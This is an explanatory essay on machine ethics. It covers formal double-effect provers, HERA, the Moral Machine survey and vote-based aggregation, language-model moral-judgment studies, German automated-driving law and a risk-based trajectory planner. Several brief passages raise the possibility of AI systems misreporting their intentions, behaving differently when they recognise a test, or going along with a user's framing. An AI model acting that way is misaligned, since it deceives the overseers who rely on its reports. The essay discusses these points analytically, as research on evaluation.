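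Govindarajulu and Bringsjord put two people in the trolley's path instead of five, because any number above one gives the same result. A third person stands on the side track in the switch case and beside the track in the footbridge case. Each death has a value of −1, and γ is 0.5.

Most of the conditions give the same result in both cases. No rule forbids switching the trolley or pushing the man. Either action prevents two deaths and causes one, for a total of +1, above 0.5. The agent intends to save the two people because the programmers included a formula stating that it ought to save them, and the logic turns an obligation the agent knows about into an intention. It does not intend the third person's death.

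Only F4 gives different results in the two cases. To test it, the program removes every formula that mentions the person who dies and checks whether the other two still survive. In the switch case they do, because the trolley still turns onto the side track, so the death is a side effect and the program permits switching. In the footbridge case, nothing stops the trolley once the formulas about the man are removed, so his death is a means and the program rejects the push.

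Simulating the trolley's movements took 0.6 to 1.1 seconds per run, and each case had two runs, one with the action and one without. The prover took 0.57 seconds to check F1, F3a and F3b for both cases together. F4 took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 for the footbridge. The total of about 4.2 seconds would have been fast enough for the managers at Commerce, who had about 16 minutes between learning of the runaway and choosing a track, but it is too slow for a car about to crash.

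The dispatchers at Commerce would have had more trouble with the program's input. Each case needed 38 or 39 formulas, all of which the program treats as certain, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord said that their system could not handle uncertainty. Somebody would have had to enter a formula for the slope of the line, but nobody in the dispatchers' office knew that the line sloped.

F4 also conflicts with a common judgment about Thomson's loop case, where the diverted trolley will still reach the five unless it hits a man on the way. His death is a means of saving them, so double effect forbids turning the trolley, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord noted that most philosophers accept actions of this kind. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a "doctrine of triple effect" to allow them, provided that the agent does not intend the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote that their version of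 double effect also covers Kamm's doctrine, but it is hard to see how, because a program that applies F4 would still reject turning the trolley in the loop case. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) later sketched an algorithm for automating more of the proofs in the same logic.

The 2017 program could also check decisions made by other software, if that software reveals what it intends and what it treats as forbidden. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagined two self-driving systems that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both choose the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. They behave the same way, but only the system without that intention satisfies the doctrine of double effect. An inspector could ask a system whose workings are hidden to state its intentions, but would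 have to trust that it answered honestly.

### HERA and its causal models

Lindner and Bentzen's Kantian test is part of HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a free software library that applies several ethical principles to the same case. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel thought an action was more likely to be widely acceptable if several principles permitted it (*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, 2017). When the principles disagree, a robot can pause and ask people what they think. Their prototype robot, IMMANUEL, also explains its verdicts aloud.

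HERA cannot look at a railway and see what is going on. For the trolley problem, a person has to supply all of this:

- the actions: throw the switch, or refrain
- the consequences: the one person dies, or the five die
- the causes: the one dies if the agent throws the switch, and the five die if it does not
- the values: −1 if the one dies and +1 if he lives, −5 if the five die and +5 if they live
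- the intention behind throwing the switch: to prevent the five deaths

Throwing the switch scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the utilitarian principle permits only throwing the switch. The Pareto principle forbids an option only if some alternative improves on it without making anything worse. It permits both options here, because each kills someone the other would spare. The doctrine of double effect permits throwing the switch, because the one person's death does nothing to save the five.

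Lindner and colleagues also tried a case in which an overloaded boat will sink unless the crew throws the heaviest person into the sea. Double effect permits this too. That person would drown anyway if the boat sank, so throwing him overboard does not cause his death under the but-for definition.

A programmer who wanted to add the footbridge case could describe its causes in two ways, both true of the story. The programmer could write that the five survive if the agent pushes the man. The model then has the same structure as the switch model, and double effect permits the push. Or the programmer could write that the five survive if the trolley kills the man, which makes his death a means, so double effect forbids the push. To get the verdict that Thomson and most other people reach, the programmer has to know beforehand to include the man's death as a cause of the five surviving.

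*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a review of the field, praises HERA's flexibility but objects that an agent using it cannot revise its causal model when circumstances change. Lindner and colleagues also saw having to build models by hand as a limitation, and took a step toward removing it by letting a robot be uncertain about values. In their example, the robot starts by giving both baking people a cake and killing three of them a 50% chance of being permissible on utilitarian grounds. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a killing, the chance for baking rises to 80% and the chance for killing falls to 20%. The robot still can't learn what causes what, which is the information that matters in the footbridge case.

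HERA has since gained more principles. *Machine Ethics Part II*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh, lists a principle against using harm as a means and duty-based principles that focus on the action or the intention behind it.

### The Andersons' programs

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson started with a program called Jeremy, which does the arithmetic that the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham recommended. According to Rautenbach and Keet, the user enters which actions are available, how much pleasure each would bring to each person, and how likely that is. Jeremy then picks the action with the greatest net pleasure. It would presumably switch the train if the user entered similar figures for all six people. The Andersons admitted that its answers might sometimes go against obvious moral intuitions.

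Researchers then wrote programs that weigh several duties. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment, and a nurse can either accept the refusal or try again to persuade her. Accepting might score +1 for respecting her autonomy and −1 for preventing harm, while trying again might score −1 for autonomy and +1 for preventing harm. If both duties have equal weight, the options tie, so the decision depends on how much each duty matters, which can vary from case to case.

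The Andersons had the program learn from examples. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), Charisi, Dennis and colleagues explain that each example contains two actions, whole-number scores for features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy, and a label marking the more ethical action. The program searches for a general rule that fits the labels. MedEthEx, a medical version, dealt with a dilemma involving three duties and 18 possible cases. It needed only four training cases to find a principle that covered the others.

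This method efficiently extends judgments that experts already share. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, insisted that AI researchers must respect the expertise of ethicists, and their method depends on that expertise because ethicists supply the labels. The method would be less useful for a runaway train, because an ethicist would have to label either switching or abstaining as better, and even Thomson changed her mind about what a bystander should do.

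*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a reply to the Andersons, instead proposes a single duty to "satisfice" expected welfare, which means choosing an action that is good enough but not necessarily the best. The machine would not have to weigh duties against each other, but like Jeremy, it would need figures for everyone's welfare.

### Who prepares the case

Most programs of this kind need a person to describe the situation to them. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 48 systems and found that only 27% processed their input automatically. For the rest, a person had to turn each case into formulas, numbers or structured text.

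A language model could now do much of that work by reading a description of an emergency and writing the causal model. A formal reasoner such as HERA could then apply the principles without making logical errors. But the language model would also be deciding whether the five survive because of the push or because of the man's death, and the verdict in the footbridge case depends on that decision. Somebody would have to check the causal model, though reading a dozen lines is easier than writing them. Using a language model's account of its own intentions as input for the double-effect program would be riskier, because of the honesty problem that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord pointed out.

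Interest in formal methods has outlasted the early programs. On December 1, 2026, Robohub reported on a University of Manchester tutorial about formal ethical agents and robots.

### How researchers checked their programs

More than half of the systems in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The survey lists HERA as having no evaluation. About half of the rest were tested by comparing their answers with some standard, and the other half had formal proofs.

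Tolmeijer and colleagues found a problem with every standard. Public opinion can be badly wrong, as it was where most people accepted slavery. Ethicists disagree, even on fundamental issues. The law is clearer, but it doesn't cover most of everyday morality, including most lies.

Proofs avoid some of this, because they compare a program with a written specification. One method is model checking, in which software goes through every situation a program can get into and checks that it always meets the specification. Louise Dennis and colleagues, whose work the survey lists under this method, built an agent that ranks principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". When every option breaks some principle, the agent picks the least unethical option. Charisi and colleagues think such rule-based systems have the advantage that engineers can verify them before use. They also think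 these systems work best in limited settings where designers can predict which decisions will come up.

A railway is a fairly good example of such a setting. But a proof cannot show that the specification is right. If engineers had used the printed version of F1, with its extra negation sign, a prover could have confirmed that their program followed it exactly. Dennis's agent also relies on other software to identify which principles each action would break. If that software misclassified a track worker as equipment, the agent could apply its ranking correctly and still kill the worker.

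### LaCroix's objection

According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, researchers in the field tend to use dilemmas to check whether an implementation has succeeded. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, calls this a category mistake. In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset and a way of scoring a program's performance on it. This works for image recognition because a picture either shows an apple or does not, but LaCroix argues that a moral dilemma has no right answer by design. Philosophers vary the details of a story until people's intuitions change, and then ask what explains the change. They can conclude only that if someone has particular intuitions, a certain principle accounts for them.

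Foot's tram driver is one of his examples. Foot was writing about abortion, not trying to find out what tram drivers should do, and the tram case was useful to her because people had no settled opinions about it.

If researchers take the "correct" answers from a survey, a high score shows only that a program's answers match those of the respondents. LaCroix worries that companies will still advertise a product as ethical because it did well on a set of trolley problems.

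Someone who doubts that moral facts exist could reply that agreement with people is the best measure available. LaCroix accepts this but says it misses his point, because researchers often present such results as if they had measured ethics itself.

A better reply is that a dilemma can have a right answer relative to a particular theory, even if nobody knows which theory is true. The doctrine of double effect permits turning the trolley and forbids pushing the man, so a program that claims to follow the doctrine and approves of both contains a mistake. The same kind of check shows what is wrong with Rautenbach and Keet's Kantian argument. LaCroix concedes something similar in a footnote, saying that dilemmas could validate a program if, for example, utilitarianism turned out to be correct. But finding mistakes requires only knowing which theory the programmer meant to use.

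This reply justifies Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's two simulations, which show that their program follows the doctrine in two standard cases. The reply does not show that a machine ought to follow the doctrine. They supported that claim partly with experiments in which people's choices matched the doctrine, and LaCroix's objection applies to that step.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also wanted better tests. They thought the lack of agreed answers mattered less than it might seem, because real dilemmas are rare and people mostly agree about ordinary cases. They suggested that experts in each field put together typical cases with answers they agree on. A set for driverless trains could include a passenger caught in a door and a crew working beside the line.

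## The Moral Machine survey and language models given the same questions

Philosophers or programmers supplied the answers for most of the programs described so far. In June 2016, researchers at the MIT Media Lab began asking the public instead. Their website, the Moral Machine, showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked what the car should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. Some of the same researchers proposed letting cars decide by a vote based on visitors' answers. Other researchers have given the same dilemmas to language models.

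### How the website built its dilemmas

In each dilemma, the car could stay on course or swerve, and each choice killed one of two groups and spared the other. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy in the car.

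Each session had 13 dilemmas, one of which was entirely random. The other 12 included two for each of six attributes: species, number, age, fitness, social status and gender. An age dilemma, for example, had one young group and one elderly group. These 12 were drawn from about 26 million possibilities. The website also randomly varied three more attributes: which group would survive if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

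The site collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. To estimate how much an attribute mattered, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often people spared characters with one version of it than with the other, averaged over everything else that varied. For age, the difference was 0.49. Each choice spared exactly one of the two groups, so people saved the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. The website assigned the other attributes at random, so differences in them, such as whether characters were crossing legally, cancel out between young and old characters.

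| Attribute | People more often spared | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | Strong |
| Number | More characters over fewer | Strong |
| Age | Young over elderly | Strong |
| Law | Legal crossers over jaywalkers | Moderate |
| Social status | Higher over lower | Clear but weaker |
| Fitness | Fit over large | Clear but weaker |
| Gender | Women over men | Clear but weaker |
| Position | Pedestrians over passengers | Weak |
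| Action | Staying on course over swerving | Weak |

Among individual characters, people were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. The criminal ranked below the dog and above only the cat.

Almost half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed any of the nine preferences. For example, men and women both favored female characters, though women did so more strongly.

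Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues used a program to group the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by similarity of preferences, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern, where people also showed a stronger preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. A car that followed local preferences would therefore need different settings in Germany and France.

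Some of the differences match differences in institutions. People in countries with more economic inequality favored high-status characters more, and people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

### Letting the car take a vote

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues turned the website's data into a program that chooses what a self-driving car does in a moral dilemma. They meant it as a last resort, for when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. The program works in four steps.

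1. **Collect choices.** The data came from 1.3 million visitors, who had made 18.3 million choices between two outcomes.
2. **Model each voter.** The program describes every outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls or male athletes it involves. For each voter it finds 23 weights that give higher scores to the outcomes the voter chose. The larger the gap between two scores, the more confident the program is about what that voter would choose.
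3. **Average the weights.** This produces a single set of weights for all 1.3 million voters. The program does it in advance, because a car has only a split second in an emergency.
4. **Decide.** The car scores each available outcome with the averaged weights and picks the highest.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters here. Once the program has averaged the weights, the outcome with the highest score wins or ties for first under most common rules. In other voting systems, the choice usually matters more because different rules can produce different winners.

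The averaging itself can change the winner, however. Suppose there are three voters.

| | Score for swerving minus score for staying | Chance of choosing to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Voter A | +1 | 84% |
| Voter B | +1 | 84% |
| Voter C | −3 | 0.1% |
| Average | −0.33 | 56% |

The car stays on course even though two voters want it to swerve, because voter C's more extreme weights make the average score negative. A vote that counted everyone equally would make the car swerve. Such disagreements were rare in the real data, where the averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% of tests with ten.

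Those percentages show that the program represents its models of the voters well, not that it represents the voters themselves well. Each model rests on about 14 answers. In a simulation with 20 invented voters whose true preferences the researchers knew, even 30 answers per voter produced the right winner only 84.3% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues thought that later methods, which let the program use what it learns about one voter to model others, would reduce this problem.

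They also described a use for the method that seems easier to defend. 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, has to decide which organizations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the work and would be affected by the results. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) suggests voting-based systems for kidney exchanges, for assisting judges and for cars with failed brakes.

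### Whether the answers should guide a car

Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose to take part. Awad and colleagues accepted that the sample might not match any country's population, but thought it was close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people likely to use driverless cars first. *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* summarizes Etienne's objection that the website does not represent the general view of society.

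Awad and colleagues defended the data by pointing out that the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its moral preferences differed too (a correlation of 0.49). That would be unlikely if the answers were mostly noise, so it is good evidence that the differences between countries are partly real. It supports the averages less, because tech-savvy visitors might lean the same way everywhere. The random error in the age result is only 0.0008, but more visitors of the same kind would not remove this bias.

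Visitors also had to choose one of two outcomes. Someone who thought that gender should not matter could not say so, and could only pick at random or follow a rule such as always staying on course. An average near zero could therefore mean that people do not care about an attribute, or that they have opposing preferences that cancel out. Visitors could not choose to brake, either. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, participants in another survey preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this produced the best outcome.

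Even a perfectly representative survey would show only what people prefer, and deciding which preferences to act on requires other reasons. Visitors favored executives over homeless people, but Awad and colleagues did not propose that cars should do the same. They offered the three strongest preferences as building blocks for discussion, and one of those, sparing the young, conflicts with German guidance against weighing personal traits.

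Awad and colleagues argued that people will not buy driverless cars, or tolerate them on the road, if they find the cars' rules repugnant. They said a government that decides not to favor children should expect a backlash when a car kills one, and should prepare its explanation in advance. This is a good reason to run the survey, but a weaker reason to use its results to program a car. The voting program has 23 weights, including those for gender and occupation, and would use them all unless someone removed some. Noothigattu and colleagues admitted that the choice of features was contentious. LaCroix, who also objects to using dilemmas as benchmarks, reports that Awad said the experiment's original purpose was purely descriptive.

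Noothigattu and colleagues quote a further argument for voting from Vincent Conitzer and others. Combining many people's moral views might produce a better system than any one person's, because individual mistakes would cancel out. But mistakes cancel out only if they differ from person to person, so voting would not remove a prejudice that most voters share, and the preference for high-status characters may be one.

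Awad and colleagues noted in their manuscript that they had measured preferences before driverless cars faced such choices on the road, and that people might think differently once there were identifiable victims.

### Adding risk

The Moral Machine's dilemmas assumed that a car could detect everyone's age and predict with certainty who would die. Awad and colleagues called this assumption technologically unrealistic, but needed it to keep the project manageable. One possible defense is that if the same risky situation occurs a million times, some deaths are certain in total, so a choice about certain deaths still applies. Krügel and Uhl (2024) replied in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that this argument ignores the trade-off between how likely a crash is and how bad it would be.

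They gave an example of why the trade-off is hard. A car can expose one person to a one-in-two chance of death, or two people in the same vehicle to a one-in-three chance of dying together. The second option has more expected deaths (0.67 rather than 0.5) but a lower chance that anybody dies. Patents from Google and Waymo describe cars that compare maneuvers by their expected harm, but Krügel and Uhl pointed out that the patents don't specify who decides how severe each harm is.

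Krügel and Uhl surveyed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany. Each saw a driverless car traveling between two other road users and moved it left or right, in 99 small steps, to where they thought it should drive. The chance of a collision was very small and lowest in the middle. Moving closer to one vehicle made a collision with it more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

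People left more room for the vehicle with more people in it, by about 2.2 steps for each additional passenger, rather than simply minimizing the chance of a crash. With five passengers on one side and one on the other, they placed the car about nine steps from where it would be with one on each side. Like the Moral Machine's visitors, they cared about numbers, but this survey let them express that preference by degrees. They also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

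The results were similar when participants imagined themselves riding in the driverless car, even though leaving the middle raised their own risk. A follow-up survey confirmed that about nine in ten understood this. Earlier research had suggested a more selfish attitude. According to *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, people approved of cars that would sacrifice the driver to save more lives, but preferred to buy one that put the driver's safety first. The two findings may be compatible, since someone can accept a slightly higher risk to protect five strangers and still refuse to buy a car that would certainly kill its driver.

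### Ordinary driving

In *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, which NC State (2023) announced, Dario Cecchini, Sean Brantley and Veljko Dubljević objected that trolley-style dilemmas leave out the driver's character and everyday traffic. They proposed using virtual reality to study everyday driving scenes instead of crashes. Each scene would vary the driver's character and intentions, whether the driver obeys the traffic rules, and the outcome.

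Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) tested the same three factors with written scenes in *Morality on the road*. In one scene, a caring or abusive parent driving a child to school reaches a yellow light and either stops or speeds up. The child then either arrives on time or misses school after a minor accident. The 274 respondents, who all had at least a master's degree in philosophy, rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was. All three factors affected the ratings.

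The respondents' own ethical theories had no detectable effect on how much weight they gave each factor. "That means we can generalize the findings," Dubljević told NC State, though he also wanted tests with broader populations and in more languages. His caution is justified, because the study could easily have missed a moderate difference with only 37 of the 274 respondents in the deontological group, and philosophers may judge traffic situations differently from other people.

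These results differ from the Moral Machine's mainly because the respondents were judging a driver's conduct rather than choosing victims. Outcomes mattered, but so did rule-following and motive. A carmaker can program a car to stop at a yellow light fairly easily. It is less clear what would count as good character in a car, although a car could perhaps have data showing that it was carrying an injured person to a hospital.

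### How closely language models match people

Researchers had begun putting these questions to language models by 2024. That year, Kazuhiro Takemoto published a version of the Moral Machine experiment for language models, and Zhijing Jin and colleagues released a study that used trolley problems in multiple languages. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 versions of models, including GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek. They ranged from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

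Most of the models judged 10,000 dilemmas generated from the same nine attributes, and those that reason at length before answering judged 5,000. Takemoto calculated each model's nine preferences as Awad and colleagues had for people. He then measured the straight-line distance, in nine dimensions, between the model's preferences and the human averages.

Larger models gave answers closer to people's, with the distance falling by about 21% for each tenfold increase in parameters. On this trend, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for only half of the variation between models.

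Reasoning before answering also brought models closer to the human averages, especially small models. Takemoto's fitted equation implies that reasoning cuts the distance by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters, by 9% at 100 billion, and not at all at 1,000 billion. Newer models were no closer than older ones after he accounted for size and reasoning, but 95% of the models dated from 2024 or 2025, which is too short a period to show a gradual trend. He also had to use published estimates of model size for companies that keep it secret.

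Takemoto described closeness to the human averages as alignment and suggested that larger models would be more reliable in safety-critical uses. The measure is weak evidence for this, because a model would have to share people's preference for executives over homeless people to get a perfect score, and would lose points for ignoring status. Takemoto acknowledged that he was measuring agreement with one set of averages, mostly from Western participants, and not with a universal moral standard. A model that matched those averages would match opinion less well in the Eastern cluster, where the preference for the young is weaker.

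### Rewording the question

Takemoto gave all his models the same prompts, so his results do not show how much the answers depend on the wording. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) examines this for the trolley and footbridge cases. The original prompt stated that the model knew the trolley problem, included the question "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no. Naming the problem might trigger an answer the model learned in training, without any reasoning about the case. "Should I" might encourage the model to agree with the user, or to refuse. The study therefore adds seven trolley variants and four footbridge variants, which describe the scene without naming the problem, put "no" before "yes", or use neutral wording. The researcher ran the original prompt 1,000 times in each condition and each variant 100 times.

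*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Sachdeva, 2026) measured how rewording 2,939 everyday disputes affected models' verdicts. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Minor edits to the text changed 7.5% of verdicts, but that is mostly ordinary randomness, since models gave a different verdict 4% to 13% of the time when asked the identical question again. Telling the same story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. The changes were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases. Crash dilemmas are ambiguous by design, so verdicts on them might be at least as unstable, though Sachdeva did not test them.

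Training can make a model's moral verdicts more stable in one respect but not another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model trained to argue about moral questions. After the training, its verdicts held steady when the researchers reordered the material, but it accepted the user's framing in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. In 44% of cases it sided with the narrator whichever party told the story, barely down from 45.3%.

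People's moral judgments also change with the order and wording of the questions, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports that it is unsettled whether these effects are larger in language models. A carmaker could still reasonably demand more consistency from a machine than from a survey respondent, because the same software may run in every car it sells.

A car would also have to work from camera images. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives runaway-trolley dilemmas to models that process pictures as well as text. Its prompts specify the race, sex and occupation of everyone involved, including the person at the button. As the title indicates, visual distraction made the models' moral reasoning worse, so a model's answers to written dilemmas may not carry over to camera images.

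### What an answer predicts about behavior

In all of these experiments, the model answers questions rather than controlling a vehicle. The instructions for the crash dilemmas in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) state that the experiment is hypothetical and that "no one is actually harmed." The model answers in a fixed numerical format, sometimes as a passenger and sometimes about a car carrying other people. The format makes the answers easy to compare, but the experiment leaves out most of what a driving system has to do, such as recognizing a child, estimating the chance of a collision and braking in time.

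Research on honesty in language models has the same gap between stated answers and behavior. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) measured whether models recommended deception, and acknowledged that this does not capture what a model would do under stress. Stated answers can still be a useful warning. If a model answers that a car should spare the executive, engineers have a reason to look for the same bias in anything built on that model. A reassuring answer is weaker evidence, because a question about a trolley is easy to recognize as a test. To learn how the model behaves, researchers could give it the controls of a simulated car, leave trolleys out of the instructions, and record where it steers.

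## Germany's crash rules and a driving program built on ethical principles

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving instead of putting the choice between crash victims to a vote. In 2021 parliament wrote some of the commission's rules into the Road Traffic Act. Researchers in Munich have since built a program designed to distribute risk fairly throughout a drive, not only when a crash is about to happen.

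### What the Ethics Commission decided

The commission, led by former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, had 14 members, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The transport ministry published its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017), which contains 20 rules. Under rule 5, manufacturers must design cars to prevent critical situations from arising, for example by improving sensors and brakes or limiting where the cars drive. Rules 7 to 9 cover unavoidable crashes.

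- Rule 7 puts human life first. A car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.
- Rule 8 concerns decisions between one human life and another. The commission thought that these depend too much on the actual situation for anyone to standardize them, or to program them in a way that is ethically beyond question.
- Rule 9 bans any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also bans offsetting victims against one another. However, "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." People who help to create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

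The reasoning behind rule 8 comes from criminal law. A German driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may still decide that he was not culpable. The court judges afterwards, when it knows the circumstances, whereas a programmer has to decide long before the crash and for every car that runs the software. The commission did not think that the court's kind of judgment could be written into code. The Technical University of Munich published an interview with Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, as *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, under the line "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies."

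They can't entirely avoid it, though. A car that has people on both sides and no room to stop will do something, even if it only brakes in its lane, and whoever wrote the software chose that response. The commission seems to have recognized this difficulty, because it wanted an independent public agency to collect lessons from such accidents.

### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

The *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909), Germany's Road Traffic Act, is more than a century old, but section 1e dates from 2021. It covers vehicles that drive themselves, with no human driver, inside an approved operating area. Such a vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

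- Its purpose is to avoid and reduce harm.
- If the vehicle can only choose which of several legally protected interests to harm, the system considers how important each one is, and human life has the highest priority.
- If the vehicle can only choose whose life to endanger, the system does not weight lives further by personal characteristics.

The German government (Bundesregierung) explained these conditions in its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). It gave age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics. It also argued that lawmakers could not settle particular dilemmas in advance, because any list of them would have gaps, and that a general framework for programmers was more suitable. Parliament has amended the Act several times since, most recently in May 2026, but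 the wording of the three conditions is still the same as in the bill. The research service of the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag) described Germany in 2026 as a pioneer in automated driving legislation.

Much of section 1e covers what the vehicle must do by default. If it develops a serious fault, loses its radio link or reaches the limits of what it can handle, it must stop in the safest place it can find and switch on its hazard lights. A remote human supervisor can tell it to carry out a maneuver, but the vehicle must check the maneuver first and stop instead if the maneuver would endanger anyone. A check like this might have prevented Rio Tinto's train collision, if the union is right that a controller sent an override to the wrong train.

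The Act also requires the vehicle's keeper to store data from accidents and near-accidents, including speed and acceleration, and to give the data to the Federal Motor Transport Authority on request. This partly meets the commission's wish for an agency.

### Whether a car may count lives

If a car must hit either one pedestrian or five, Section 1e neither permits nor forbids it to hit the one. The ban on weighting people by personal characteristics does not obviously apply, because the number of people on each side is not a characteristic of any of them. A court could read the duty to reduce harm as a reason to hit fewer people. But the government wrote that any rule for dilemmas must respect the constitution's guarantee of human dignity, which is the usual German argument against trading one life for several. The government's explanation of the three conditions doesn't mention the number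 of people at risk.

The commission's view is unclear. According to a parliamentary paper from the Deutscher Bundestag, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries could be defensible only if the program does not consider personal traits, offset victims against one another or sacrifice uninvolved people. The commission wanted more research and discussion on this point, according to the same paper.

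This can be understood by looking at when the choice is made. A manufacturer may adopt a setting that reduces injuries across its whole fleet, when nobody yet knows who will be standing where and the setting may lower everyone's risk. German law already has general rules that affect who lives, such as the criteria for distributing donor organs. Offsetting begins when a car has detected one person on the left and five on the right, and sacrifices the one to save the five.

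This distinction is weaker than it looks, because a setting that reduces injuries across a fleet does so partly by steering cars toward the one person in cases like this. The most plausible reading is that a German car may follow a general policy of reducing injuries, but may not swerve onto a sidewalk and hit a bystander to do so. Foot's tram driver, with workers on both tracks, would probably be allowed to steer toward the one worker. Until a court rules on a real crash, manufacturers can't be sure this reading is correct.

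German regulations do not allow a self-driving vehicle to prioritize its occupants' lives over other people's.

### How the Munich planner works

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a program that chooses a car's path and speed. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023. The program repeats four steps.

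1. It generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user nearby.
2. It sorts the paths into classes of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk goes into a lower class.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the highest class that has any paths in it.
4. The car sets off along the path with the lowest cost, and the program starts again one time step later.

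Risk here is expected harm, which is the probability of a collision, p, times the harm it would cause, H. A neural network predicts where each road user will go, giving a spread of possible positions around the most likely one. From this spread, the program calculates the probability that the car will collide with that road user.

Harm is a number from 0 (nobody is hurt) to 1 (the worst possible injury). It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a road user's speed:

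Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv₁ − c₂))

The masses are m₁ and m₂, the speeds are v₁ and v₂, and α is the angle between the directions of travel. The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside a vehicle and people outside one, and c₂ depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary cyclist at 50 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle weigh 90 kg together, the cyclist's speed changes by about 47 km/h and the car's by about 3 km/h.

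Geisslinger and colleagues scaled harm by the probability of a serious injury or worse because they did not want to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. This scale in effect gives a death the same weight as any other serious injury.

A path usually has a different risk at each moment. The program keeps only the highest value, since adding them up would count the same collision many times:

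R = the maximum over time of p × H

### The cap and the cost

The cap works as a strong preference. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. If every path exceeds it, the car still has to take one, and the program then chooses based only on risk, without considering comfort or travel time.

Below the cap, all three count, so the car may accept slightly more risk to a cyclist in order to arrive sooner. A car that accepted no risk could not drive at all. Geisslinger and colleagues pointed out that speed limits already involve the same kind of trade-off. They did not propose a value for the cap.

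The risk part of the cost combines four terms:

Risk cost = w₁T + w₂E + w₃M − w₁S

| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| T, total risk | ΣRᵢ / n | The average risk across all n road users |
| E, equality | Sum of the differences in risk between every two road users / number of pairs | How unevenly the path spreads the risk |
| M, worst-off | (highest Hᵢ)^γ | The worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
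| S, responsibility | ΣrᵢRᵢ | A discount for risk to people who caused the danger |

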